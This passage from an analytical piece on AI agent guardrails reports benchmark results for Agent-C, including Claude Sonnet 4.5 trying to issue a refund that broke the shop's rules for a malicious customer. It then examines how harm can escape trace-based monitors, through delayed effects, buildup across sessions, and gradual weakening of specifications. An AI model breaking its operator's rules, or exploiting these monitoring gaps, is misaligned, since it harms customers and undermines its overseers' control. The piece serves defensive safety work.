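Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Some of the customers were malicious, including one who wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account, although the rules allowed only the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions contained the rule. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

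*Conformance* measures how well agents follow the rules, and *utility* measures how many tasks they complete without breaking the rules. The table compares Agent-C with two other guardrails. DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge, and AgentSpec checks rules about actions but not about the state of the tools.

| Guardrail | Average conformance of open-weight models | Utility of Qwen3-32B on shop tasks |
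|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Agent-C also raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. Their utility rose by about four percentage points.

A system that blocks every call that breaks a rule should achieve perfect conformance, provided developers have translated the rules correctly. The increase in utility is more informative, because a monitor that only refused calls would have made the agents less useful. Agent-C instead gets the model to look for an acceptable call.

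### What happens after the conversation

In these tests, a trace covers one task with one customer. Suppose an impostor who knows a customer's email address passes the identity check and has a refund paid to a gift card. Every call follows the rules, and the trace doesn't include the loss, which the real customer notices three weeks later.

A developer could also use Agent-C to guard the coolant planner by requiring a successful toxicity test before any call that orders a release. If the test lasts 90 days and the poisoning takes 23 years, the planner can obey the rule and still poison the town. Because the poisoning isn't a tool call, it would appear in a trace only if the agent were still running in year 23 and one of its tools reported illnesses. Even then, Agent-C couldn't prevent the poisoning by refusing a call.

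Harm can also build up over many sessions. If a planner orders one unit of additive in each of 60 conversations, and 60 units are enough to poison the town, no single conversation looks dangerous. Agent-C can still block the last order if the tool state includes the total released so far and a rule requires that total to stay below 60. A record of calls that restarts with each conversation would not show the buildup.

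### Changing the rule after the release

A system that runs for years will probably outlive the first version of its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help suggest new specifications, criticise proposals and find cases where two versions differ. Ammann's plan includes version control for specifications. Allowing revisions is sensible, since the first version will contain mistakes, but it also gives an operator a way to escape responsibility for late harm.

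Suppose that in year 10 an AI assistant proposes to replace G¬c with "no mass poisoning through year 22". During the latency, comparing the two versions on all existing records can't reveal that the new one is weaker. On the coolant trace, they agree every year through year 22. In year 23, the trace violates the old version but not the new one.

A logical comparison can reveal in year 10 that the new version of the specification allows something the old one forbade. A program searches for a trace that satisfies the new version and violates the old one, and here it finds one with a poisoning in year 23. If no such trace exists, the new version is at least as strict. Under Ammann's plan, a database would accept a change only if it came with a proof. Engineers could use the same rule to require a proof that a revised specification still implies the old one.

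People sometimes have good reasons to weaken a rule, so banning all weaker versions would be too strict. Lanotte's approach is a compromise that keeps each obligation under the version of the rule in force when it arose. This requires an event that starts the obligation. In G(a → G¬c), "no mass poisoning after a release", each release starts a separate obligation, but G¬c alone has no such event.

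People still lose protection from later releases. Suppose a rule forbids mass poisoning for 30 years after each release, and in year 10 the authority shortens this to 20 years. A release in year 11 can then poison people in year 34 without breaking the rule. The authority could also reach 20 years by cutting one year at a time. Each cut would look minor compared with the previous version, but after ten cuts the rule would allow a new release that poisons people 23 years later. The authority could see how much protection it had given up by also comparing every proposal with the original rule.
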